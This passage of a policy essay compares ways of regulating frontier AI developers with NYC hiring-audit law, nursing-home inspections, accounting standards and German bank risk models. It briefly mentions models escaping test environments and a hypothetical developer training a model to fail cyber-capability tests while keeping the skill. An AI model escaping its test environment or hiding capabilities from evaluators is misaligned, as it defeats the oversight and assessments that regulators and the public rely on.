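Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the AI Office can demand technical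 documents and corrective steps.

The AI Office used these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

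Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, declined to name the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

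Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman linked the requests to the summer's escapes from test environments and said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. If it succeeds, it will no longer need to rely on a developer's own results.

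The AI Office can also get information from a panel of sixty independent scientists, a lead scientific adviser, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The chapter's chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel in 2025 because they considered existing legal protection inadequate. Accounts of enforcement up to early December 2026 describe questions to developers but mention no fines or model recalls.

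### Too prescriptive, or too much left to developers

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the Code goes too far. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, which is only a few lines long and leaves far more uncertainty. Meta's objection to the Code's scope is stronger. The Act requires a company to assess and mitigate risk, while the Code specifies a management structure, forecasts of future models and a yearly review. A company that signs gives officials many more grounds for finding fault.

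Supporters can reply that signing is voluntary, and that the Code allows other methods if a developer can show that they work at least as well. Smaller companies may use simplified procedures. The Stelling study is also strong evidence that the measures are familiar to the industry.

Delay is a more serious objection where releases follow one another quickly. A company that advertised for evaluators for twenty business days and then gave them another twenty to work would spend eight weeks on this step. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and Astra at the beginning of September. A developer can shorten the delay by keeping evaluators under contract, but it can't do so the first time, and there may be too few good evaluators to serve every company at once.

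Fixed details can also go out of date. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but in this industry a list of four risks could become outdated sooner. The Code reduces this problem by fixing mostly procedures and deadlines, which become outdated more slowly than tests do, and by requiring developers to look for risks beyond the list.

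The opposite objection is that the Code leaves the most important choices to the companies it is supposed to restrain. They set the risk tiers, choose the safety margin and decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Office may receive its first full account of a model on the day of release. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report first and the full one fifteen business days later, when millions of people may already be using the model.

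AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful and expects the requirements to make companies' practices safer. The developer must explain in writing why its tiers keep risk acceptable, and the AI Office can question the explanation, test the model and order changes. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the regulator doesn't have to approve the company's rules before they take effect.

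That defence works only if officials can recognise a bad argument about a technology that the developer understands better than they do. The chairs did not take this for granted, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to a hundred people and the whole team implementing the Act to two hundred. They praised the existing staff but observed that urgent deadlines left nobody to track where the technology was going. They also warned that unless the Commission changed how it recruits, the best specialists would go to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays unusually well for a government employer and has no regulations to enforce.

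## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year for bias by race and sex, using a formula set by the city. Unlike the European Code, the law seems to spare officials from judging a company's arguments about its own technology. But each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tools.

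The law applies to employers, most of which rent their software from another company, and it addresses the unfair rejection of job applicants. It therefore offers little evidence about how to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk. It is better evidence of what happens when firms judge for themselves whether a precise duty applies to them, which can happen in any industry.

### An exact formula without a pass mark

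The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids an employer to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

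The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio. In the city's own worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

- white selection rate: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%
- Black selection rate: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%
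- impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

The auditor does the same for men and women and for combinations of race and sex. Two clerks applying the formula to the same data would get the same answers, so it is about as transparent, in Diver's sense, as a duty can be.

Local Law 144 prescribes a measurement but sets no performance standard, such as a minimum ratio. It doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb federal agencies have long used, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring procedure may be discriminatory. An employer whose tool scored 0.4 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

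The audit may also never report on the smallest minorities. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which is statistically sound because results from so few people prove little. In the city's example, Native American women fall below that threshold and have the only ratio under 0.8. Their ratio is 0.79 because the tool selected 7 of 17, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

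Missing data can matter more. The example excludes 250 people whose race or sex the employer did not know. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio for Black applicants would fall below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 published audits and found that most of them reported results consistent with the four-fifths rule, but that missing data could often have concealed a violation.

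They also object that the required figures do not reflect how employers use the tools. When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

### Who decides whether the formula applies

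The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement.

Suppose two employers use the same program and combine its score with an interview and a work sample. The first gives the score 34 per cent of the weight and the other two criteria 33 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 34 per cent and the score and work sample 33 per cent each, so it doesn't need one, provided it never lets the score overrule the other criteria, even though an applicant would see no difference between the two employers. Many recruiters have no fixed weights, so whether the score counted most depends on how the employer describes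 its own deliberations.

The employer makes this judgement privately. It need not file a claim of exemption or give reasons, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. The scope test is reasonably precise, more so than most phrases in the European Code, but it depends on facts that only the employer knows.

Civil society groups foresaw this and repeatedly asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rule. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. The condition is defensible, since a program that only sorts applications hardly needs a yearly audit, and an employer that escapes the law by relying less on software may have done what the city wanted.

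### Few reports, and no way to interpret the silence

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students checked the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Each student spent up to half an hour on an employer, and the researchers verified what the students found and invited the employers to correct mistakes. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, the students found only 14 reports and 12 notices.

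It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues reject that conclusion, because an employer without a visible report might:

- use no such tool
- use one without having heard of the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen not to publish
- have published the report somewhere hard to find.

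Another innocent explanation for a missing notice is that employers may send notices directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and an outsider cannot tell which one is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not determine how many were required to.

The employers' replies suggest that the law's scope was a large part of the explanation. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have answered honestly and correctly. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. However, 26 replies are too few to generalise from. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates,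 so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

Later searches also found few audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 per cent of these companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Almost all the impact ratios in the Cornell sample were above 0.8, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

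Employers have a motive to hide bad results, because anyone suing them for discrimination could use published results as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for withholding an audit at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. They could not prove that employers were suppressing bad audits, but the pattern is consistent with it. Because bad results may be missing, nobody can use the published ratios to tell whether discrimination has fallen. Even the employer that gave up its software may have replaced it with more biased recruiters, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

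### What auditors had to settle for themselves

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Most approved of the law's purpose, but they said the definition of a covered tool left "huge loopholes". Some first had to persuade new clients that an audit was worth paying for.

Auditors had less trouble with the formula than with the data that went into it. The city gave little guidance on how to choose the data, and one auditor said somebody acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's records that "would give stellar results". Software vendors, which the law does not bind, were often reluctant to hand over data. According to Groves and colleagues, the city's rules do not allow auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, but some auditors reported that people in the trade still inferred them from names.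 One client that had no records of its applicants' sex assumed that half were women because half the population is.

The auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some thought it ruled out giving a client any advice, while others sold advice alongside the audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore apply the same formula to the same tool and publish different ratios.

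### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. This review is the best test of whether readers agree about the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

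Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The state's auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's complaint line. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The state's auditors also re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

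All 32 companies had published audits, so this gap does not come from disagreement over whether the law covered them. The two public bodies reached very different conclusions about whether these companies had followed the law. Their reviews agreed on only about half of the 32 companies if the 17 potential violations involved 17 different companies, and on more if a few companies accounted for most of the violations.

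The department may not have looked very hard, so this does not show that the rules were ambiguous. Its commissioner told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The state's auditors found that the department had hardly used the technical experts available elsewhere in the city government. The 17 findings are also only potential violations, and the department has not agreed to investigate them all.

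The review also showed the weakness of relying on complaints. Mayuga testified that the department had not received many. But applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice, and an employer that decides, rightly or wrongly, that it is exempt does not send a notice or post an audit. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble detecting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

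### Promises and changes in 2026

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, track when yearly audits are due and consult technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement, which is plausible for employers that publish audits but less so for those that have quietly decided the law doesn't apply to them.

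The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. The city's supervision of its own agencies has a similar gap. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office, in another review, raised concerns about relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

By contrast, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, as well as requiring notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition is less precise than an impact ratio, but it addresses discrimination directly.

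### What carries over to frontier developers

Conduct under New York's exact formula was inconsistent because employers could decide whether it applied and auditors had to decide what data to put into it. Frontier developers could exploit the same weakness to a degree that depends on which decision the law leaves to them.

Frontier AI developers have little room to deny that a law covers them. California's thresholds are numerical, and so few developers might meet them that a regulator could question every one. New York has too many employers for a regulator to do the same.

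Developers have much more room to decide whether a particular duty has been triggered. OpenAI, for example, read its framework as requiring extra safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. Incident reporting comes closest to null compliance. California keeps incident reports confidential, so if the public hears nothing about a model's escape from a test environment, the developer may have reported it, judged it to fall outside the legal definition, or broken the law.

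Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it, so that employers no longer decide whether the law applies to them. They also suggest collecting all audits in one public repository. A duty to report every intrusion by a model would similarly stop AI developers from deciding which intrusions to report.

Where a law has to let developers judge whether a duty applies to them, it could at least require them to send the regulator a dated statement, with reasons, each time they conclude that one does not. With so few developers, this would be a small burden, and officials would have a specific claim to check. They would still need the skill and time to check it, which New York's department lacked even when the audits were already public.

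## How inspectors and accountants read precise and broad standards

New York's two reviews of the same 32 companies could not distinguish the effects of unclear rules from those of lax enforcement. A cleaner test of inter-rater agreement would have two assessors visit the same place without consulting each other. Regulators seldom allow this, partly because defence lawyers could use a poor result against them. John Braithwaite, who devised enforced self-regulation, and Valerie Braithwaite looked for such studies in the early 1990s. Almost all the ones they knew of came from nursing homes.

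### Measuring agreement

Suppose two inspectors separately visit the same 100 homes and decide whether each home meets a standard on privacy and another on fire exits. (The figures are invented.)

| | Privacy | Fire exits |
|---|---|---|
| Both inspectors pass the home | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first finds a fault | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second finds a fault | 5 | 5 |
| Both find a fault | 45 | 0 |
| Same verdict | 90% | 90% |
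| Same verdict expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Faults found by both, as a share of those found by either | 82% | 0% |

The inspectors give the same verdict in 90 per cent of homes on both standards, but on fire exits they never find a fault in the same home. Each passes 95 homes out of 100 on fire exits, so they would agree about 90 per cent of the time even if they chose which homes to pass at random. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

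### Thirty-one standards or five hundred

In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia's federal government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes. It had negotiated them with the states, the industry, unions and consumer groups, and they were vague enough for everyone to accept. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. In the United States, inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors were responsible for over a thousand standards once state rules were included.

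Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit in *The Politics of Legalism* that they had expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable and used to apologise for them to American officials. They and their colleagues then tested the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. One of two experienced nurses working for the researchers inspected the home at the same time, without discussing the standards with the team. The nurse and the team each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before they compared ratings and argued about the differences.

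On the homelike environment, the team and the nurse gave identical ratings in 88 per cent of homes before they conferred and 94 per cent afterwards. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores, where 1 means perfect consistency, rose from 0.93 to 0.96. The homes met an average of only 18 of the 31 standards, so easy passes do not explain the agreement. Two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, which means that 88 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.75.

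Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare these results with three American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes. The American researchers measured the share of cited faults that both teams cited, which is a much harsher measure than the share of identical ratings. In Wisconsin, for example, state and federal teams cited 437 faults between them in 20 homes and agreed on only 8 per cent. But if each team rated about 500 items per home, they gave the same verdict on roughly 96 per cent of items, which looks better than the Australian figure. Almost all of those matching verdicts are passes, so kappa is a fairer basis for comparison. The estimates below are rough, and those for the American studies assume that faults made up a small share of the items.

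| Study | Homes | Timing of the two visits | Faults cited by both, as a share of those cited by either | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | 8% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | About 9% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same time | 58% | 0.7 |
| Australia, homelike environment | 50 | Same time | | 0.75 |

On this basis, the Australian standards did far better than the American ones in two of the studies and hardly any better in the third. Timing could explain part of the difference, since the American teams that visited together agreed much more often, but it probably does not explain all of it. A home changes little in a day, and if homes had corrected their mistakes between visits, the later team should have found fewer faults. In Tennessee it found twice as many. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that the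 Australian standards were more reliable "by a wide margin". The figures support a weaker claim that would still surprise most theorists, that 31 vague standards produced verdicts at least as consistent as those from hundreds of detailed ones.

### What inspectors do with too many rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite base their explanation on 103 inspections that the research team watched in the two countries. American inspectors did not have time to check hundreds of standards, so they checked some, and the selection varied. A team with a pharmacist found faults with drugs, and a team with a sanitarian found faults with hygiene. Inspectors in some states had forgotten certain standards. One inspector estimated that her colleagues used about a tenth of the state rules repeatedly and never cited most of the others.

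Simple arithmetic shows how much disagreement this could cause. Suppose two teams that make no mistakes each check a fifth of the standards, chosen independently at random. Both will catch a given fault 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and at least one will catch it 36 per cent of the time, so they will agree on only 11 per cent of the faults that either finds. This is close to the results from Wisconsin and Tennessee. Real inspectors don't choose at random, but the example shows that conscientious inspectors could agree this rarely.

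One inspection team passed a home on every dietary standard because the kitchen was so bad that the team had no time to examine it properly. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of the same standards. The official record of the first visit showed no dietary problems.

The long list of rules also gave inspectors more discretion, although it was meant to give them less. They usually formed an overall view of a problem and then searched for a rule that covered it. The same fault might lead to one citation, three or none, depending on how hard they looked. They could also choose to cite either a rule that the home had broken before, which made the fault a repeat violation, or a minor rule with no real consequences.

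An Australian team of nursing-home inspectors could discuss all 31 standards one by one, list the good and bad points under each, and explain every rating to the home's management. The team settled many questions about what a standard meant by asking the residents. Managers of nursing-home chains complained that inspectors gave different ratings to two homes that served identical food. But the inspectors were judging whether residents liked the food, and residents in the two homes could reasonably differ. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents are enjoying their lunch even though they are unlikely to agree on what tastes good.

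Detailed instructions on how to gather evidence had a similar drawback. An evaluation of New York's inspections found that inspectors sometimes disagreed because some did more than the instructions required. One type of bedsore check called for reading the patient's chart. An inspector who watched staff treat the sore and saw poor care reached a different verdict from a colleague who had only read the chart. The evaluators counted the extra work as a mistake.

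### Doubts about the comparison

American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors did not make this check on their first visit, so both the team and the nurse would have missed any such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that the Australian visits reliably exposed only the problems that "shallow digging" could uncover. In Diver's terms, the study provides evidence about transparency and much less about congruence.

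The Australian results also come from pairs of assessors trained in the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. Longer lists of rules also give teams more ways to disagree about which rule a fault falls under, even when both have noticed it. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this but reply that a home is no better off for knowing that its inconsistent treatment was a statistical artefact.

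The hardest problem is that the two countries differed in much more than the number of standards. Australian homes were smaller, inspectors and managers attended courses on the standards, and industry and government were less inclined to fight in court. Any of these could have made Australian verdicts more consistent. In an earlier Wisconsin experiment, teams of professionals rated homes on just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, so Americans could also judge fairly consistently from a short list. But that experiment covered only nine homes, and a British checklist for residential care homes had a reliability of just 0.38, which rose to 0.67 only after researchers dropped the least reliable items.

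### What happened to the Australian scheme

Australia replaced the scheme with accreditation after 1997. Homes assessed themselves before the inspectors arrived, and managers usually suggested residents who would be good to interview. Inspectors spent more time on documents and on whether the home had a system for improving its care. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports that inspectors found compliance in over 99 per cent of their assessments and rarely imposed sanctions when they found non-compliance. Two assessors who passed homes at that rate would agree 98 per cent of the time by chance alone.

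Inspectors were still judging broad outcomes, as they had before 1997, but they had become much less willing to record a failure. Braithwaite and colleagues consider the later scheme more captured by the industry than its English and American counterparts, but they credit it with making homes take continuous improvement seriously. The ratings were also somewhat informative. Among homes that closed between the first two rounds of accreditation, 74 per cent had received less than the full three years of accreditation, compared with about 7 per cent of those that stayed open. After further scandals in the late 1990s and in 2006, the government paid for more visits, including at least one unannounced visit a year.

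Campaigners for simpler law often cite the Australian case without mentioning these later events. An article in the Star Tribune on Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody* credits the improvement in Australian homes to staff and owners who no longer had to follow checklists and could think for themselves. This explanation leaves out the inspectors, who under the original scheme often returned two or three times to homes with serious failings. The evidence of improvement is mostly indirect. In Queensland, for example, the estimated share of homes with a residents' committee rose from 3 per cent in 1986 to 90 per cent in 1991. Such committees may give residents real influence or may be symbolic structures of the kind Edelman described.

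### Certainty from principles

John Braithwaite developed a general theory from the nursing-home findings in *Rules and Principles* (2002), arguing that rules give more certainty when the matter is simple and stable, while principles can give more when it is complex and changing. A speed limit is a good rule because roads and cars change slowly and everybody can read the sign. In a complex field, lawmakers respond to each gap with another rule, and the rules begin to overlap and conflict. A company with good lawyers can then pick the rule that suits it. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, in the *Houston Law Review*, similarly argues that beyond a certain point more complexity makes legal requirements less certain.

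Braithwaite still wanted rules in complex fields. His companion paper, *Making tax law more certain*, proposes that the legislature make a few overarching principles binding, including one against tax avoidance, and then write sets of rules for the most common transactions as examples of how the principles apply. If a rule conflicts with a principle, the principle overrides it.

For the cyber tests described earlier, the binding principle might be that a model must not seriously help attackers, and the 200 named exercises would illustrate how to check this. A developer that trained its model to fail those exercises while keeping the underlying skill would then be breaking the law. The European Code partly follows this approach, since readers must resolve doubts in light of its purpose, but Braithwaite's principle would override even a clear rule.

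The proposal works only if judges, officials and firms understand the principle in much the same way, and Braithwaite discusses how to cultivate that understanding. This requirement makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure on a lack of shared understanding. It also means a legislature cannot achieve the promised certainty through drafting alone.

### Accountants and the bright line

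The nursing-home inspectors were judging other people's work. A frontier developer applying its own safety framework is more like a company preparing its own accounts, because both have a stake in the result.

American accounting rules long required a company to record a lease much like a debt-financed purchase if, among other tests, the lease covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life. A company that wanted a machine with a ten-year life could therefore lease it for seven years and four months and keep the debt off its balance sheet. Under a broader standard, the company would have to decide whether the lease had transferred most of the risks and rewards of ownership. Stopping two months short of the 75 per cent threshold would no longer make an obvious difference, and an auditor or regulator might later disagree with the company's decision.

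In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments on chief financial officers' reporting decisions. They varied the precision of the accounting standard and the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's financial reporting. Under the less precise standard, the officers agreed with one another more and were less likely to report aggressively, that is, to choose an accounting treatment that makes the company look better.

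A likely reason is that a precise threshold makes creative compliance easier. Some officers will take advantage of the threshold and others will report what they consider the economic reality, so their answers diverge. The audit committee's effect fits this explanation, because a strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no detectable effect under the vaguer one, perhaps because the officers were already careful. Precise rules may therefore do less damage in a company whose directors watch management closely.

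Evidence from real companies is less favourable to principles. *Principles based accounting standards, audit fees and going concern*, a study of American firms, found that those relying more on principles-based standards reported less conservatively, meaning they were less inclined to recognise probable losses before probable gains. Managers may have used the greater freedom to delay bad news. But auditors charged these firms lower fees and were less likely to warn that they might go out of business, so the auditors apparently did not regard them as riskier. The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect, because the firms in this study were not randomly assigned to one kind of standard, and firms in different businesses rely on different standards. However, an officer in an experiment has no bonus or share price that depends on the answer.

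A vague standard can also protect an aggressive choice if enough companies make the same one. The accounting researchers Kathryn Kadous and Molly Mercer found in 2012 that under a less precise standard, jurors were less likely to find auditors negligent if the auditors had followed industry norms. The caution that Agoglia and colleagues observed may therefore fade as an industry settles on a convenient interpretation of the standard. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so they could settle on one quickly.

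### Do frontier assessors meet the conditions?

In the Australian scheme, inspectors and nursing home directors learned the standards together, and about 93 per cent of the directors had attended a course on them. When the researchers asked 410 directors to rate their own homes, the directors' ratings matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average. Many presumably knew the official verdict already, because their homes had just been inspected, but they evidently understood what the inspectors meant. There seems to be no comparable course for the people who assess frontier models. These assessors work for developers, government institutes and small organisations such as METR, and often devise the tests as well as judging the results. They are a small group, so a course for all of them would be fairly cheap to run.

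Shared understanding of a broad standard is harder to create for AI than for nursing homes. Nurses have a common training and tradition, and almost everyone has lived in a home. Richard Posner, an American judge quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), thought that standards matching "lay intuitions about right behavior" could be more certain than a network of technical rules. The same quotation gives "homelike environment" as an example of a principle that people readily absorb. Few people have intuitions about whether a safeguard is "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and specialists disagree. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about when OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards. The Australian inspectors' best method of settling a vague term was to ask the residents, but the people whom an AI model might harm cannot tell an assessor whether its safeguards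 are adequate.

A dangerous capability also resembles a medication error more than unpleasant decor, because an assessor will miss it unless they look in the right way. Broad standards for AI would therefore need assessors with enough time and access to follow up on anything suspicious, as the best nursing-home inspectors did.

Of the conditions that helped nursing-home inspectors, repetition is the one that assessors of frontier AI would lack most. The inspectors visited many broadly similar homes and could learn from each disagreement before the next visit. There are so few frontier developers that an assessor would see few cases, and experience with last year's models might not apply to this year's. Kaplow's reasoning favours principles when cases are rare, but assessors who see few cases don't get the practice that made the Australian principles work.

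Some duties on developers need little of this expertise. Deadlines for reporting incidents and requirements to publish a risk tier are simple and stable, so exact rules would suit both under Braithwaite's theory. For the vaguer duties, regulators could create some of the missing practice by having assessors from different organisations grade old model reports independently, compare their answers and argue about the differences. The set should include reports on models that later caused trouble, because otherwise the assessors might only learn to agree with one another.

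## Gaming a self-assessment and gaming a fixed test: bank risk models and diesel emissions

Assessors can agree on a verdict and still be wrong if the company has shaped the evidence. Large German banks assessed the risk of their own loans and underestimated it, which lowered the capital they had to hold. Volkswagen faced a fixed official emissions test that applied to every car maker, and wrote software that recognised it. In both cases, researchers later compared the official figures with what happened in practice.

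### How a bank could lower its own requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put into the business, plus the profits they have left there. When borrowers fail to repay, shareholders bear the losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks often prefer to hold less capital than the public would like, because they can then lend more for each dollar of capital and because governments tend to rescue large banks that fail. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

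In 1988 the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree on international rules, sorted loans into a few broad classes. A bank had to hold capital worth 8 per cent of an ordinary company loan, so a loan of €10 million required €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was safe or risky. This gave banks a reason to lend to riskier borrowers, who pay more interest.

The committee's second set of rules, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks base their capital requirement on their own estimates of risk, chiefly the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The bank enters its estimate in an official formula, which gives the capital required. Like New York's impact ratio, the formula is exact, but the regulated company supplies the numbers that go into it. Smaller banks mostly kept the flat requirement, known as the standard approach.

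Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate what the formula requires for the median estimate in their German data, 0.38 per cent, and for a somewhat higher one. On an unsecured loan of €10 million, the figures are:

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Capital as a share of the loan | Capital for €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach, no estimate needed | 8% | €800,000 |
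| 0.49% | 5.85% | €585,000 |
| 0.38% | 5.19% | €519,000 |

A bank that believes the figure is 0.49 per cent but reports 0.38 per cent needs €66,000 less capital for this loan. With €100 million of capital, it could make about €1.93 billion of such loans instead of €1.71 billion. Nobody could prove the estimate wrong from this one loan, because the borrower will very probably repay whichever figure is right.

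To use a model to set its capital, a bank had to show that it had relied on the model internally for at least three years and get its supervisor's approval. The bank then had to check the model every year and correct it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. But supervisors had a great deal to check, because many banks each had more than a hundred models, which together had thousands of parameters. Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Code requires official approval before a developer relies on its own tests.

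### Two banks lending to the same company

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, only 45 applied to use their own models, but they made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models in stages over several years, so the same bank could have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others still under the standard approach. It had to report default estimates for both. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012.

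| Loans by the 45 banks | Bank's estimate sets the capital | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average default rate the banks predicted | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the official formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults on the loans where a low prediction saved them capital, but those loans defaulted more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that these predictions were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. They were too low in all five years, through a recession and a recovery, so the financial crisis alone cannot explain the error. For loans under the standard approach, the same banks' predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

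The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan in each group. Both banks had to estimate the same probability of default, because a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower when it determined the lender's capital requirement.

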